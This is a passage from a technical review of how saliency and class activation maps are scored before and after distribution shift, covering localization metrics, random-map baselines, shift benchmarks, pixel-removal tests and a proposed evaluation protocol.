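PxAP multiplies each precision by the rise in recall at that step and adds up the results, which gives 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.68. Lower thresholds contribute nothing because they add only background cells, which can't raise recall.

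The corner cell affects the four scores very differently. If it were 0 instead of 1, the miss would become a hit and PxAP would rise to 1. The IoU at 0.5 would rise only to 0.75, because the threshold would still exclude the cow's faintest cell. The share of heat would rise only to 0.63, because the rest of the background would still contain a little heat.

Hits and IoU can also disagree on real X-rays. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for fluid around the lungs that counts as a hit with an IoU of only 0.078. It also shows a radiologist's annotation that counts as a miss despite an IoU of 0.682, because the point the radiologist marked lies outside the reference outline.

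If the thresholds are set relative to the map's peak, scaling the whole map down by a constant factor changes none of the four scores, so the raw peak needs to be reported separately.

### When the score moves but the map does not

PxAP has an awkward property for work on distribution shift, which is that the score of a worthless map depends on the size of the objects. Let f be the share of all pixels that belong to objects. A random map has no information about where the object is, so at any threshold it highlights about the same fraction q of the object's pixels as of the background's. Its precision is then:

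q × f / (q × f + q × (1 − f)) = f

The fraction q cancels, so precision is f at every threshold and the area under the curve is also f. A random map's PxAP is therefore about 0.6 on close-ups where objects fill 60% of the pixels and 0.1 on photographs where they fill 10%. (This holds for large numbers of pixels. For the 16-cell grid, luck raises the average random score from 0.25 to 0.37.)

The other scores have similar baselines. A uniform map puts a share f of its heat on the object, a random peak hits the object with probability f, and highlighting the entire image gives an IoU of f. When the annotation is a box, f is the share of the image that the box covers. *Score-CAM* notes that objects often fill most of the image in ImageNet's validation set, which makes such images unsuitable for this kind of test. *Respect the model* (2024) defines the share of heat "without consideration of the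 object size". The enrichment score from the hospital study corrects for size, and would be 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the cow.

Suppose a classifier's source images are close-ups in which the object covers half the pixels (f = 0.5), and its target images are taken from further away, so the object covers a tenth (f = 0.1). In both sets, one threshold highlights 80% of the object's pixels and 20% of the background's. The maps separate object from background equally well, but precision at that threshold is 0.80 on the source images and 0.31 on the target images. Someone comparing PxAP scores would conclude that the maps had deteriorated.

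Reports should at least give f next to each score, but subtracting f doesn't fully solve the problem. Precision in this example still falls from 0.60 to 0.23 when expressed as a share of the possible gain over the baseline. A better approach is to compare images with objects of similar size, or to add a score that doesn't depend on f, such as the chance that a random object pixel is brighter than a random background pixel. That chance is 0.92 for the cow.

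Classification errors can lower a localization score even when the maps don't change. Top-1 localization accuracy, a popular measure, counts an image as correct only if both the predicted class and the box are right. Suppose the true class's map gives a good box for 70% of images, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a shift reduces classification accuracy from 80% to 50%, top-1 localization accuracy falls from 56% to 35%. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* recommends scores that assume perfect classification, which in practice means drawing the map for the true class. It also found that localization was often best early in training, before the classifier had learned its task well, so localization and classification accuracy need not change together.

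A shift study should ideally also score the predicted class's map, since that is the map users will see when they have no labels.

### An object mask tests plausibility

All the scores above measure plausibility when used with object masks. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* states the assumption behind the pointing game and IoU: a map for a label should highlight a region that overlaps a human-drawn box for that label.

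The assumption fails for the cow on the beach, where the camel map is faithful but would count as a miss. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) similarly argues that misses may be the most informative cases because they can reveal a classifier that uses the background.

Saporta and colleagues imagine a model that either uses the right region or doesn't, and a heatmap method that either correctly shows which region the model used or doesn't. Three of the four combinations can produce a poor localization score, and the score alone can't identify which one occurred. In the combination they call a nightmare, people reject a sound model because of a bad map.

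Good scores are also ambiguous, because a bad model with a bad map can score well. For example, a map that always highlights the middle of the image will do well on photographs of centred objects, whatever evidence the model uses.

One remedy is to score each map with two tests. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines the pointing game, which tests whether the map agrees with annotators, with an "Alteration Game", which tests whether the highlighted region matters to the classifier. A map that fails the first test but passes the second suggests that the classifier has learned something effective but unexpected.

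### A planted cue can test faithfulness

Another option is to build a dataset in which the shortcut's location is known. Researchers plant a cue that predicts the label in training, then check whether the map highlights it. Several standard datasets work this way, though their designers mostly wanted to test accuracy rather than heatmaps:

- Colored digits give each handwritten digit a color that usually matches its label.
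- Waterbirds pastes birds cut out of photographs onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while in testing each kind is split evenly.
- Spawrious consists of AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as snow, jungle and beach. The pairing of breeds with settings changes between training and testing.

Colored digits are poor for testing maps because the color and the shape occupy the same pixels. The map should highlight the digit whether the network uses only color or only shape. Moving the color to a patch in the corner separates the two cues and gives a small target with a low baseline, since an even map puts little of its heat there. In Waterbirds, the cue is the entire background, so if the bird covers 20% of the image, an even map already puts 80% of its heat on the cue.

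Planting a cue doesn't ensure that the network will use it. If the network doesn't use the cue, a faithful map shouldn't highlight it. So before they score any map, researchers have to change the cue, keep everything else the same and measure how the logits respond. Adebayo and colleagues did a version of this when they tested their bird-and-dog network on the backgrounds alone.

For Waterbirds, we can paste each bird onto both backgrounds. These invented numbers show the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird":

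| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 6 | 2 |
| Landbird | −1 | −5 |

Changing the background moves the lead by 4, and changing the bird moves it by 7. The network uses both, so a faithful map should show evidence on both, and a scoring rule that treats all heat on the bird as an error would be unfair. Comparing the sizes of the changes is more informative. In a network with average pooling, the difference map between the two classes must account for the whole drop of 4 when land replaces water. If its background cells account for only 1.5 and its bird cells for 2.5, the cells over the bird carry information about the surroundings, so this test can measure the same receptive-field problem.

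Such an experiment is harder with Spawrious because an image generator produced each dog and its background together, so the process yielded no dog cut-outs to paste elsewhere and no masks. A segmentation tool could supply masks, but its errors would affect the scores.

A method that finds a large, artificial cue may still miss a subtle natural one. Even when an intervention on source images confirms that the network uses a cue, the intervention has to be repeated on the target images to show that the network still uses it after a shift.

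### Choosing a shift benchmark

A benchmark is most useful for scoring maps if the shift changes one thing and the annotations stay valid. Few datasets offer both.

| Test bed | What stays the same | What changes | Usable annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The photograph | Image quality | ImageNet boxes and some masks |
| ImageNet with swapped backgrounds | The object's pixels | The background | The masks used for cutting |
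| ObjectNet | The class names | Objects, viewpoints, rooms, clutter | Boxes for the 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| Chest X-rays from new hospitals | The names of the findings | Patients, scanners, views, mix of diseases | Boxes or outlines, depending on the hospital |
| Waterbirds | The kinds of bird and background | How often they occur together | Bird masks |

ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, allows the most controlled comparison. Every corrupted image has an uncorrupted original with the same object size, class, clutter and random baseline. Boxes drawn on the originals remain valid for the corrupted images once the boxes are resized and cropped in the same way.

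Noise, fog, contrast and JPEG compression leave every object where it was, so the original mask still fits. ImageNet-C's elastic transformation, however, stretches and contracts small regions, so the mask has to go through the same transformation. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object, which smears the object beyond its original outline, and motion blur does something similar on a smaller scale.

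The strongest corruptions may leave too little of the object visible for its mask to be a useful reference. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test a different kind of method, omits the highest of the five severity levels because it alters images too drastically. Plotting scores at all five levels avoids having to choose a cutoff and shows whether the scores decline gradually or drop suddenly.

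Swapping backgrounds tests something closer to a shortcut. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) does this on ImageNet, cutting out objects with masks from the companion dataset ImageNet-S. It tests its classifier's robustness on these images, but the same masks could score heatmaps, since the object stays in place. As with any pasted region, the test needs a control, here a different background of the same kind.

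ObjectNet is more realistic and much less controlled. Crowd workers photographed household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and the best models' accuracy on it was about 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes on all 18,574 images in the categories it shares with ImageNet.

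Borji's boxes also show that clutter explains part of the accuracy drop. Giving six networks only the contents of the box raised accuracy by around 20–30%. For bananas, one of the easier classes, it rose from 27% to 70%. A map that highlights an area outside the object in an ObjectNet photograph may therefore correctly show that another object influenced the prediction.

No ObjectNet image has a matching ImageNet image, and the objects differ in size, so a lower localization score could come from the baseline, the model or the map. Where several objects of the same category were close together, Borji tried to draw one box around them all, which also makes the target bigger. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it, so it can't be used to study models that adapt to target images.

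A change of hospital is the most relevant shift for medicine and the hardest to interpret, because the annotations and X-ray views can change too. The hospital study had 191 boxes on its NIH test images, 827 outlines on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset and 1,660 boxes on X-rays from the Vietnamese hospitals. An outline is a stricter target than a box, since a box usually contains some healthy tissue. The Vietnamese set contains only X-rays taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. A better experiment would scan the same patients on two machines and have the same radiologists outline the same lesions.

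### How well maps localize before any shift

Even on familiar kinds of image, class activation maps are mediocre at locating objects. *Group-CAM* (2021) reports pointing-game results for a ResNet-50 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each. Grad-CAM scored 56.7%, Grad-CAM++ 57.2%, Score-CAM 51.0% and Group-CAM itself 57.5%, so the later methods improved on Grad-CAM by at most 0.8 percentage points.

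PxAP scores have barely changed either. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that the original class activation map scored 58.1 out of 100 with VGG-16 and 58.0 with ResNet-50 on OpenImages, another large set of photographs. With VGG-16, seven later methods scored between 3.4 points lower and 1.9 points higher. How good a score of 58 is depends on how much of the images the objects cover, but the methods can be compared fairly because they were scored on the same images.

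Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' performance on chest X-rays, a more meaningful standard than a perfect score. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 CheXpert X-rays. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point for each. The team scored the heatmaps and the second group's annotations against the first group's outlines.

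They tried seven heatmap methods and three network designs, averaging the maps of several trained versions of each network. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best. They scored only findings that the model had detected, so missed diagnoses didn't count against the maps. Even so, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Two ways of choosing the IoU threshold led to similar conclusions.

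The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM can score higher on consolidation without locating it more accurately, because the borders of consolidation are hard to define. Two groups of experts can draw quite different outlines, and a broad highlighted area may overlap the reference better than another expert's careful outline. The radiologists' best average IoU for any finding was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

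Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are the clearest case of good classification with bad localization. The model's AUC for detecting them was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 35.7%. Low resolution is probably part of the reason. Saporta and colleagues describe the maps as 14×14 grids stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell is roughly 140 pixels across and can't trace a thin tube. That could explain the low IoU, but it doesn't explain as well why a peak would miss the device altogether. The network may be using signs that usually accompany a device, or the map may be wrong. Covering the device and checking the logit would help to distinguish between these explanations.

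Localization tended to be better when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. This correlation may overstate how useful confidence is, because the analysis included false alarms and missed findings, and in the full dataset the team blanked any map whose probability was below a cutoff. A blank map has no overlap with a lesion, so the scoring method could produce some of the correlation.

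In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) set out to compare Grad-CAM across five networks on 1,190 lung CT slices from 110 patients. The paper defines scores for localization, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them. Its results are classification scores, with accuracies from 83% to 89%, and maps for ten example slices.

The conclusions also conflict. The abstract reports that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful for the vision transformer, while the discussion of the examples describes the transformer's localization as the most precise. Both could be true, since a precise map can be unfaithful, but ten pictures are too few to establish either. DenseNet-161's maps highlight the edges of the slices, which Panboonyuen suggests is a sign that the model relies on a shortcut. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested by replacing the edges.

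The localization formula divides the overlap between map and tumor by the area of the tumor, with no penalty for highlighting anything else, so a map that covers the entire slice would get a perfect score. Anyone reusing the formula should fix this flaw. Slices labelled "normal" contain no tumor, so no mask can define what the map should highlight.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compares 11 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, using ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Two of its six scores are labelled "localization", but neither uses boxes or masks. Both are computed by starting from a blurred image, restoring the regions that the map ranks highest and measuring how well the model's prediction recovers. This tests whether the regions matter to the model, so a map that highlights a shortcut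 could score very well.

On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest localization score for ImageNet photographs (0.724), but its average rank across all six scores worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT images. This suggests that a method's success on photographs poorly predicts its success on medical images. The exact ranks are uncertain, though, because the full ImageNet tables in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* give Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 instead of 2.67. In the same tables, the two localization scores are identical to three decimals for every method and network, although one measures confidence and the other counts correct predictions, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

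### Scoring the same maps before and after a shift

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It applied the same two networks and the same Grad-CAM software at the training hospital and at the new sites. These are the pointing-game hit rates for all annotated findings:

| | NIH (training hospital) | CheXpert (US) | Vietnam |
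|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated findings | 191 | 827 | 1,243 |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.7% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| Vision transformer | 18.8% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

DenseNet-121's hit rate rose at one new site and fell at the other, while the transformer's rose at both. These changes can't be attributed to the shift, because the sites differ in which findings radiologists annotated. DenseNet-121 hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Vietnam. An enlarged heart is a large target that is always in about the same place. A new mix of findings could easily move the average by 16 points even if the maps for each finding were just as accurate as before.

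The study's enrichment score gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same automatically drawn chest region everywhere. DenseNet-121's overall median stayed at about 1.6 at all three sites, but the scores for individual findings shifted. Maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at CheXpert and four of ten in Vietnam, and more concentrated for none. The largest drop was 0.23, for enlarged hearts. DenseNet-121's maps therefore seem to spread out somewhat at new hospitals, and pooling the findings hides this. It is still unclear whether the network or Grad-CAM is responsible.

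On CheXpert findings that radiologists had also located, the NIH-trained DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 57.5% and the radiologists 88.8%, a relative gap of 35%. The gap on the same dataset was 29.4% for Saporta and colleagues' network, which was trained on CheXpert itself, but they scored only detected findings and averaged several trained versions of the network. Restricting the score to detected findings raised the NIH-trained network's CheXpert hit rate from 54.1% to 68.7%, so this difference in method could account for the whole difference between the gaps.

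Most of the published evidence on artificial corruptions consists of example pictures. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) shows Grad-CAM maps for a few ImageNet-C images and remarks that a convolutional network's maps may look more appealing even though slight corruptions flip its predictions. *AR2* (2025) trains networks to produce matching maps for clean and corrupted versions of an image, so a close match after this training is not independent evidence that the maps are right.

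No published study appears to score one set of class activation maps against masks on both clean images and corrupted copies of the same images. The materials all exist, so such a study would take fairly little effort. It would draw the true class's map for each image at each severity, and either exclude geometric distortions or transform the masks to match them.

One way to measure decline is the drop in average IoU as a percentage of the clean score, which *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) uses for a network trained to draw boxes. For heatmaps, a percentage drop understates the damage unless we first subtract the score of a random map. If objects cover 30% of the pixels, a random map has a PxAP of about 0.30, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 lowers the score by 25% but halves the map's advantage over a random one.

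It would also help to report scores separately for images whose prediction stays the same under corruption and images whose prediction changes. If the scores fall only when the prediction changes, the maps are probably reflecting a change in the model's behavior. If they fall just as much when the prediction and its logits barely change, the problem is more likely in the maps, though the model could have reached the same answer from different evidence.

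A planted cue could show whether the model has changed what it relies on or the map has become inaccurate. Suppose researchers change a colored patch in the corner of clean images. The logit lead moves by 4, and the patch's cells in the difference map also account for 4. They then make the same change on foggy images. If the lead now moves by 1 and the patch's cells account for 1, the model relies less on the patch and the map is correct. If the lead still moves by 4 but the patch's cells account for only 1, the map misses evidence that the model still uses.

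## Testing maps by removing pixels from shifted images

Replacing one highlighted region tests a single image's map without an annotator or a planted cue. Removal scores extend this test to the map's whole ranking of pixels, and researchers can average them over many images. But the scores also depend on how the classifier reacts to damaged images and how confident it was before any pixels were removed, and distribution shift can change both.

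### Four removal scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order, starting where the map is brightest. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the share of pixels removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

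*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two similar scores for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Some later papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better.) To avoid relying on one cutoff, *ERASER* averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

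We can compute the deletion curve for the cow on the beach by hand if we assume that the sand, sky and cow each cover a third of the image, and that removing a region subtracts exactly what it added to each logit. The camel map ranks the sand first (5), then the sky (3), then the cow (1).

| Removed so far | Camel's lead over cow | Probability of "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.98 |
| Sand | −1 | 0.27 |
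| Sand and sky | −1 | 0.27 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.50 |

The area under straight lines joining the points is (0.98/2 + 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.50/2) / 3 = 0.43. A map that ranks the cow first, then the sky, then the sand has an area of 0.91, and the average over all six possible orders is 0.69. A lower area is better in the deletion test, so the faithful map does better than both.

The other two scores give the same result. Removing the sand lowers the probability of "camel" by 0.71, while keeping only the sand raises it by 0.01. Removing the cow's body raises the probability by 0.01, and keeping only the body lowers it by 0.71.

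A map can score well on sufficiency just by keeping more of the image, unless every map keeps the same number of pixels. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a "Fake-CAM" that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left pixel, so multiplying an image by it changes almost nothing. When they multiplied each image by its map, VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 66.42% with Grad-CAM and 0.15% with Fake-CAM. Fake-CAM also beat Grad-CAM on insertion with this network (35.70 against 19.56, out of 100), though it did much worse on deletion.

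### A masked image is also unlike the training data

As with single edits, the pixels that replace the removed ones can act as evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch restored to a plain canvas may look like a balloon. They start insertion from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges, but fill deleted pixels with a constant color, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of small blurred regions from their surroundings.

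In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original network failed mostly because the damaged images differed from those it was trained on.

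Hooker and colleagues address this problem with a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly as they replace more pixels. By this test, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did no better than a random ranking. They did not test Grad-CAM.

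ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar damage, but the network it tests is not the one that produced the maps. This is a serious drawback when the maps are used to find shortcuts. Suppose a classifier recognizes cows by the grass, and its maps correctly highlight the grass. After we remove the grass and retrain, the new network can learn to recognize the animals instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, so ROAR would give a faithful map a bad score.

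Another flaw is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole reveals a bird (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). With one heatmap method, a network given only the shapes of the removed areas reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given the full images reached 85%. A retrained network can therefore use the shapes to stay accurate after the important pixels are removed.

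Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the filling less noticeable. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Since neighbours may also be missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together, then adds a little noise.

The new filling made the results much more consistent. With a constant filling, the rankings of eight heatmap methods with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.84, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%. Without retraining, agreement between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and those from removing the least important first also rose, from 0.01 to 0.58.

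Only the second reply, ROAD's, works when the target data have no labels. ROAR needs labels to train each new network. Pseudo-labels could replace them, but the new networks would then learn the old network's mistakes, and the test would measure how well they imitate it. ROAD's published scores are accuracies, which also need labels, but its method of filling in removed pixels does not. We can fill the target image with that method and track the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted. This is arguably a better test of faithfulness than accuracy, because a map should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

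ROAD's filling probably works less well for class activation maps than these correlations suggest. Rong and colleagues tested methods that score individual pixels, whereas removing one cell of a 7×7 map leaves a hole 32 pixels wide. Filling such a hole by averaging inward from its edges produces a smooth patch that a classifier might well detect.

### What counts as a random map

A removal score means little without the score of an uninformative map for comparison. In an ImageNet insertion test from *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), random maps beat the standard method of multiplying the gradient by the input on three of four networks. The test used ordinary photographs, so distribution shift does not explain the result.

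The random map also has to be as coarse as the map under test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither method used any information about the network, but the rectangle would look like a far better explanation.

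Blurring a map has a similar effect. Blurring can't add information about the network, but when Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods, the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Results for Grad-CAM's maps were inconclusive, possibly because they are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported an early sign of this problem. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method under ROAR, but smoothing that method's maps removed the advantage.

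So Grad-CAM could score better than scattered random pixels just by removing larger patches. A fair baseline for a 7×7 class activation map is another 7×7 map, enlarged to the image's size by the same software. Shuffling the original map's 49 values is a simple way to make one, since it changes only their positions.

### Two shifts at once

Removing pixels from a target image adds a second shift to the one already present. A classifier that tolerates a grey patch on a clear photograph may fail when the same patch appears in fog. But if the target images are noisy, smoothly filling the gap removes noise along with evidence and can make the image look more like the source data. The class's score may then rise even though the map correctly marked evidence for it.

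The color used to fill in removed pixels causes a similar problem. The average grey of the source X-rays might blend in on those images but stand out on darker X-rays from a new scanner. Using the average color of the target images avoids this particular mismatch and requires no labels.

Lower initial confidence distorts the scores even if the removed pixels are filled in perfectly. Suppose the classifier's probabilities on the target images are half those on the source images at every point of both curves. A deletion score of 0.30 would then fall to 0.15, and an insertion score of 0.70 would fall to 0.35. By the usual reading, the maps would be much better on deletion and much worse on insertion, even though they rank the evidence exactly as well as before.

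Dividing by the starting probability would fix this example, but real probabilities don't shrink so neatly. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a lead of 6 on a source image and 2 on a target image, and that removing everything brings the lead to 0. In both cases, removing the highlighted region halves the lead:

| | Source image | Target image |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before and after | 6 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
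| Probability before and after | 0.998 → 0.953 | 0.881 → 0.731 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| As a share of the fall when everything is removed | 9% | 39% |

The region accounts for half of the lead in both images, but its comprehensiveness more than triples under shift. As with single edits, when the probability is close to 1, softmax turns a large drop in the lead into a much smaller drop in probability. In the deletion and insertion example, one score improved and the other worsened, but here the rise in comprehensiveness could lead someone to conclude that explanations get better under distribution shift.

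### Explanations that seemed to improve

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found such an improvement in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. Their study concerns text classifiers, but it is still the clearest demonstration of the problem. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, using six datasets: two of film reviews, one of Yelp reviews, and three of Amazon product reviews. The Amazon datasets also had a neutral class. They tested each model, without retraining, on new reviews from its own dataset and on two other datasets.

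For each prediction, they ranked the words with five explanation methods and at random. They then removed the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, or kept only those words, and averaged the results. They divided comprehensiveness by the fall in probability for a blank input, as in the last row of the table above.

The researchers expected the explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but many of the comprehensiveness scores for the model trained on Yelp rose. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation for a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies the model's attention to each word by a gradient.

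| Reviews tested | Random | DeepLift | DeepLift minus random | Scaled attention | Scaled attention minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's score rose by 31% on SST and 44% on IMDB, but its margin over randomly chosen words stayed at 0.04. The random words can't have become better explanations, so something else about the model or the reviews raised both scores. Lower confidence probably contributed, for the reason given in the softmax example, but Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this.

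The pattern extends beyond Yelp. DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose in eight of the 12 tests on unfamiliar data, while the random score rose in ten. DeepLift's margin over random grew in only three tests, and it still did not exceed zero in any of them. When the model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, DeepLift scored 0.25 and random words scored 0.27.

Raw sufficiency scores, which Chrysostomou and Aletras reverse so that higher is better, can be even more misleading. For the Yelp model, scaled attention's score rose from 0.32 on familiar reviews to 0.45 on SST, but its advantage over random words fell from 0.09 to 0.04 because the random score rose from 0.23 to 0.41. Scaled attention beat random words in every test, so it is still the best of the five methods on this evidence.

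Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an explanation method on unfamiliar data only if it scores above random. The same rule suits class activation maps, so evaluations should always report the margin over random maps on the same set of images, not just the raw score.

Softmax can also stretch the margin. In the example with leads of 6 and 2, suppose a random region accounts for a tenth of the lead and the map's region accounts for half. The margin between the two normalized scores is then 0.09 on the source image and 0.33 on the target image, although nothing about the map has changed. It therefore helps to also report how many of the random maps the real map beats on each image, because removing half the lead beats removing a tenth of it at any starting confidence.

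Margins from different models are also hard to compare. Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated these tests in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* on models with extra training for robustness. For a model trained and tested on Yelp, DeepLift's margin rose from 0.04 to 0.53 with no change to DeepLift. The new model may depend on fewer words, or it may handle damaged text better because its training included text with words masked out.

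### Bird classifiers under three kinds of shift

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on shifted images in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, a WACV 2026 paper. They studied methods that divide an image into regions and select a small set that explains the prediction. They did not score Grad-CAM or any other class activation map, and included no random baseline.

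Their source data was CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They paired it with three target sets: NABirds, which has 555 species; everyday photographs from 50 non-animal categories; and CUB photographs altered with noise and geometric distortions. In a second experiment, they used an object detector and similarly paired COCO's everyday scenes with three other target sets.

The table shows results for an existing region-selection method, SMDL, and for Gupta and colleagues' version. Both divide the image in the same way.

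| | CUB | NABirds | No animals | Altered CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, SMDL | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| Insertion, new method | 0.737 | 0.556 | 0.349 | 0.380 |
| Deletion, SMDL | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Deletion, new method | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

Gupta and colleagues say the existing methods degrade severely, with insertion and deletion scores dropping by up to 40%. In the table, SMDL's insertion score falls by even more, 57% on the photographs without animals. But its deletion score also falls, by 37% on NABirds, and a lower deletion score is supposed to be better. The explanations therefore got worse by the insertion test but better by the deletion test.

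Both scores would fall if the classifier was less confident on the target images, and it probably was. At least 355 of the NABirds species have no class of their own among CUB's 200, and none of the photographs without animals has a correct class. An insertion curve ends at the probability for the complete image, so an unconfident prediction usually gets a low insertion score however good the map is. Without random maps or the starting probabilities, the drop in insertion scores does not show that the explanations became less faithful. Gupta and colleagues also show examples in which the selected regions are fragmented or include background, but a classifier with no correct answer available may be using those regions.

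Their remedy adds a measure of certainty to the selection. For each candidate set of regions, the software adds random noise to the network's weights several times and measures how sensitive the output is to the activations in each layer. The noise is stronger for images whose features are far from the training average. If the sensitivities are unlike those for training images, the set gets a low confidence score. The software then builds the explanation one region at a time, choosing the region that most improves the sum of four scores: confidence, variety among the regions, similarity to the target class, and the effect of removing the regions.

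Comparing the new method with SMDL on the same images is fairer than comparing across datasets, because both methods explain the same classifier with the same starting confidence. The new method improves insertion in all four columns and leaves deletion about the same. The gains are modest, and most of the gap between source and target remains. On the altered CUB photographs, the new method raises insertion by 0.012, while changing how SMDL divides the image raises it by 0.048.

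In the object detector experiment, insertion improved in all eight comparisons but deletion got worse in seven. The new method may have spread its selections more widely, which wouldn't necessarily make them more faithful. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that more spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion and sharper ones on deletion. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image far from the real one. Favoring deletion also makes sense on target images, provided that a random baseline accounts for their lower starting confidence.

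### A protocol for target images

A removal test that takes these problems into account needs no labels until its last step:

1. Choose the class from the undamaged image and keep it fixed. Track its lead over the original runner-up as well as its probability. If the class changes halfway through, the curve no longer tests one map.
2. Remove the same share of the image for every map, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and record the starting lead.
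3. Repeat the test with several fillings, such as the target images' average color, a heavy blur and ROAD's neighbour averaging. If a map beats random maps with only one filling, the result probably says more about the filling than about the map.
4. Compare each map with about 20 shuffled versions of itself. Report the average margin and the share of shuffled maps that it beats.
5. Add a centred map that is the same for every image, bright in the middle and dark at the edges, to check that the real maps aren't just benefiting from centred subjects. For X-rays, the average of all the classifier's maps makes a tougher opponent.
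6. Report correct and wrong predictions separately.

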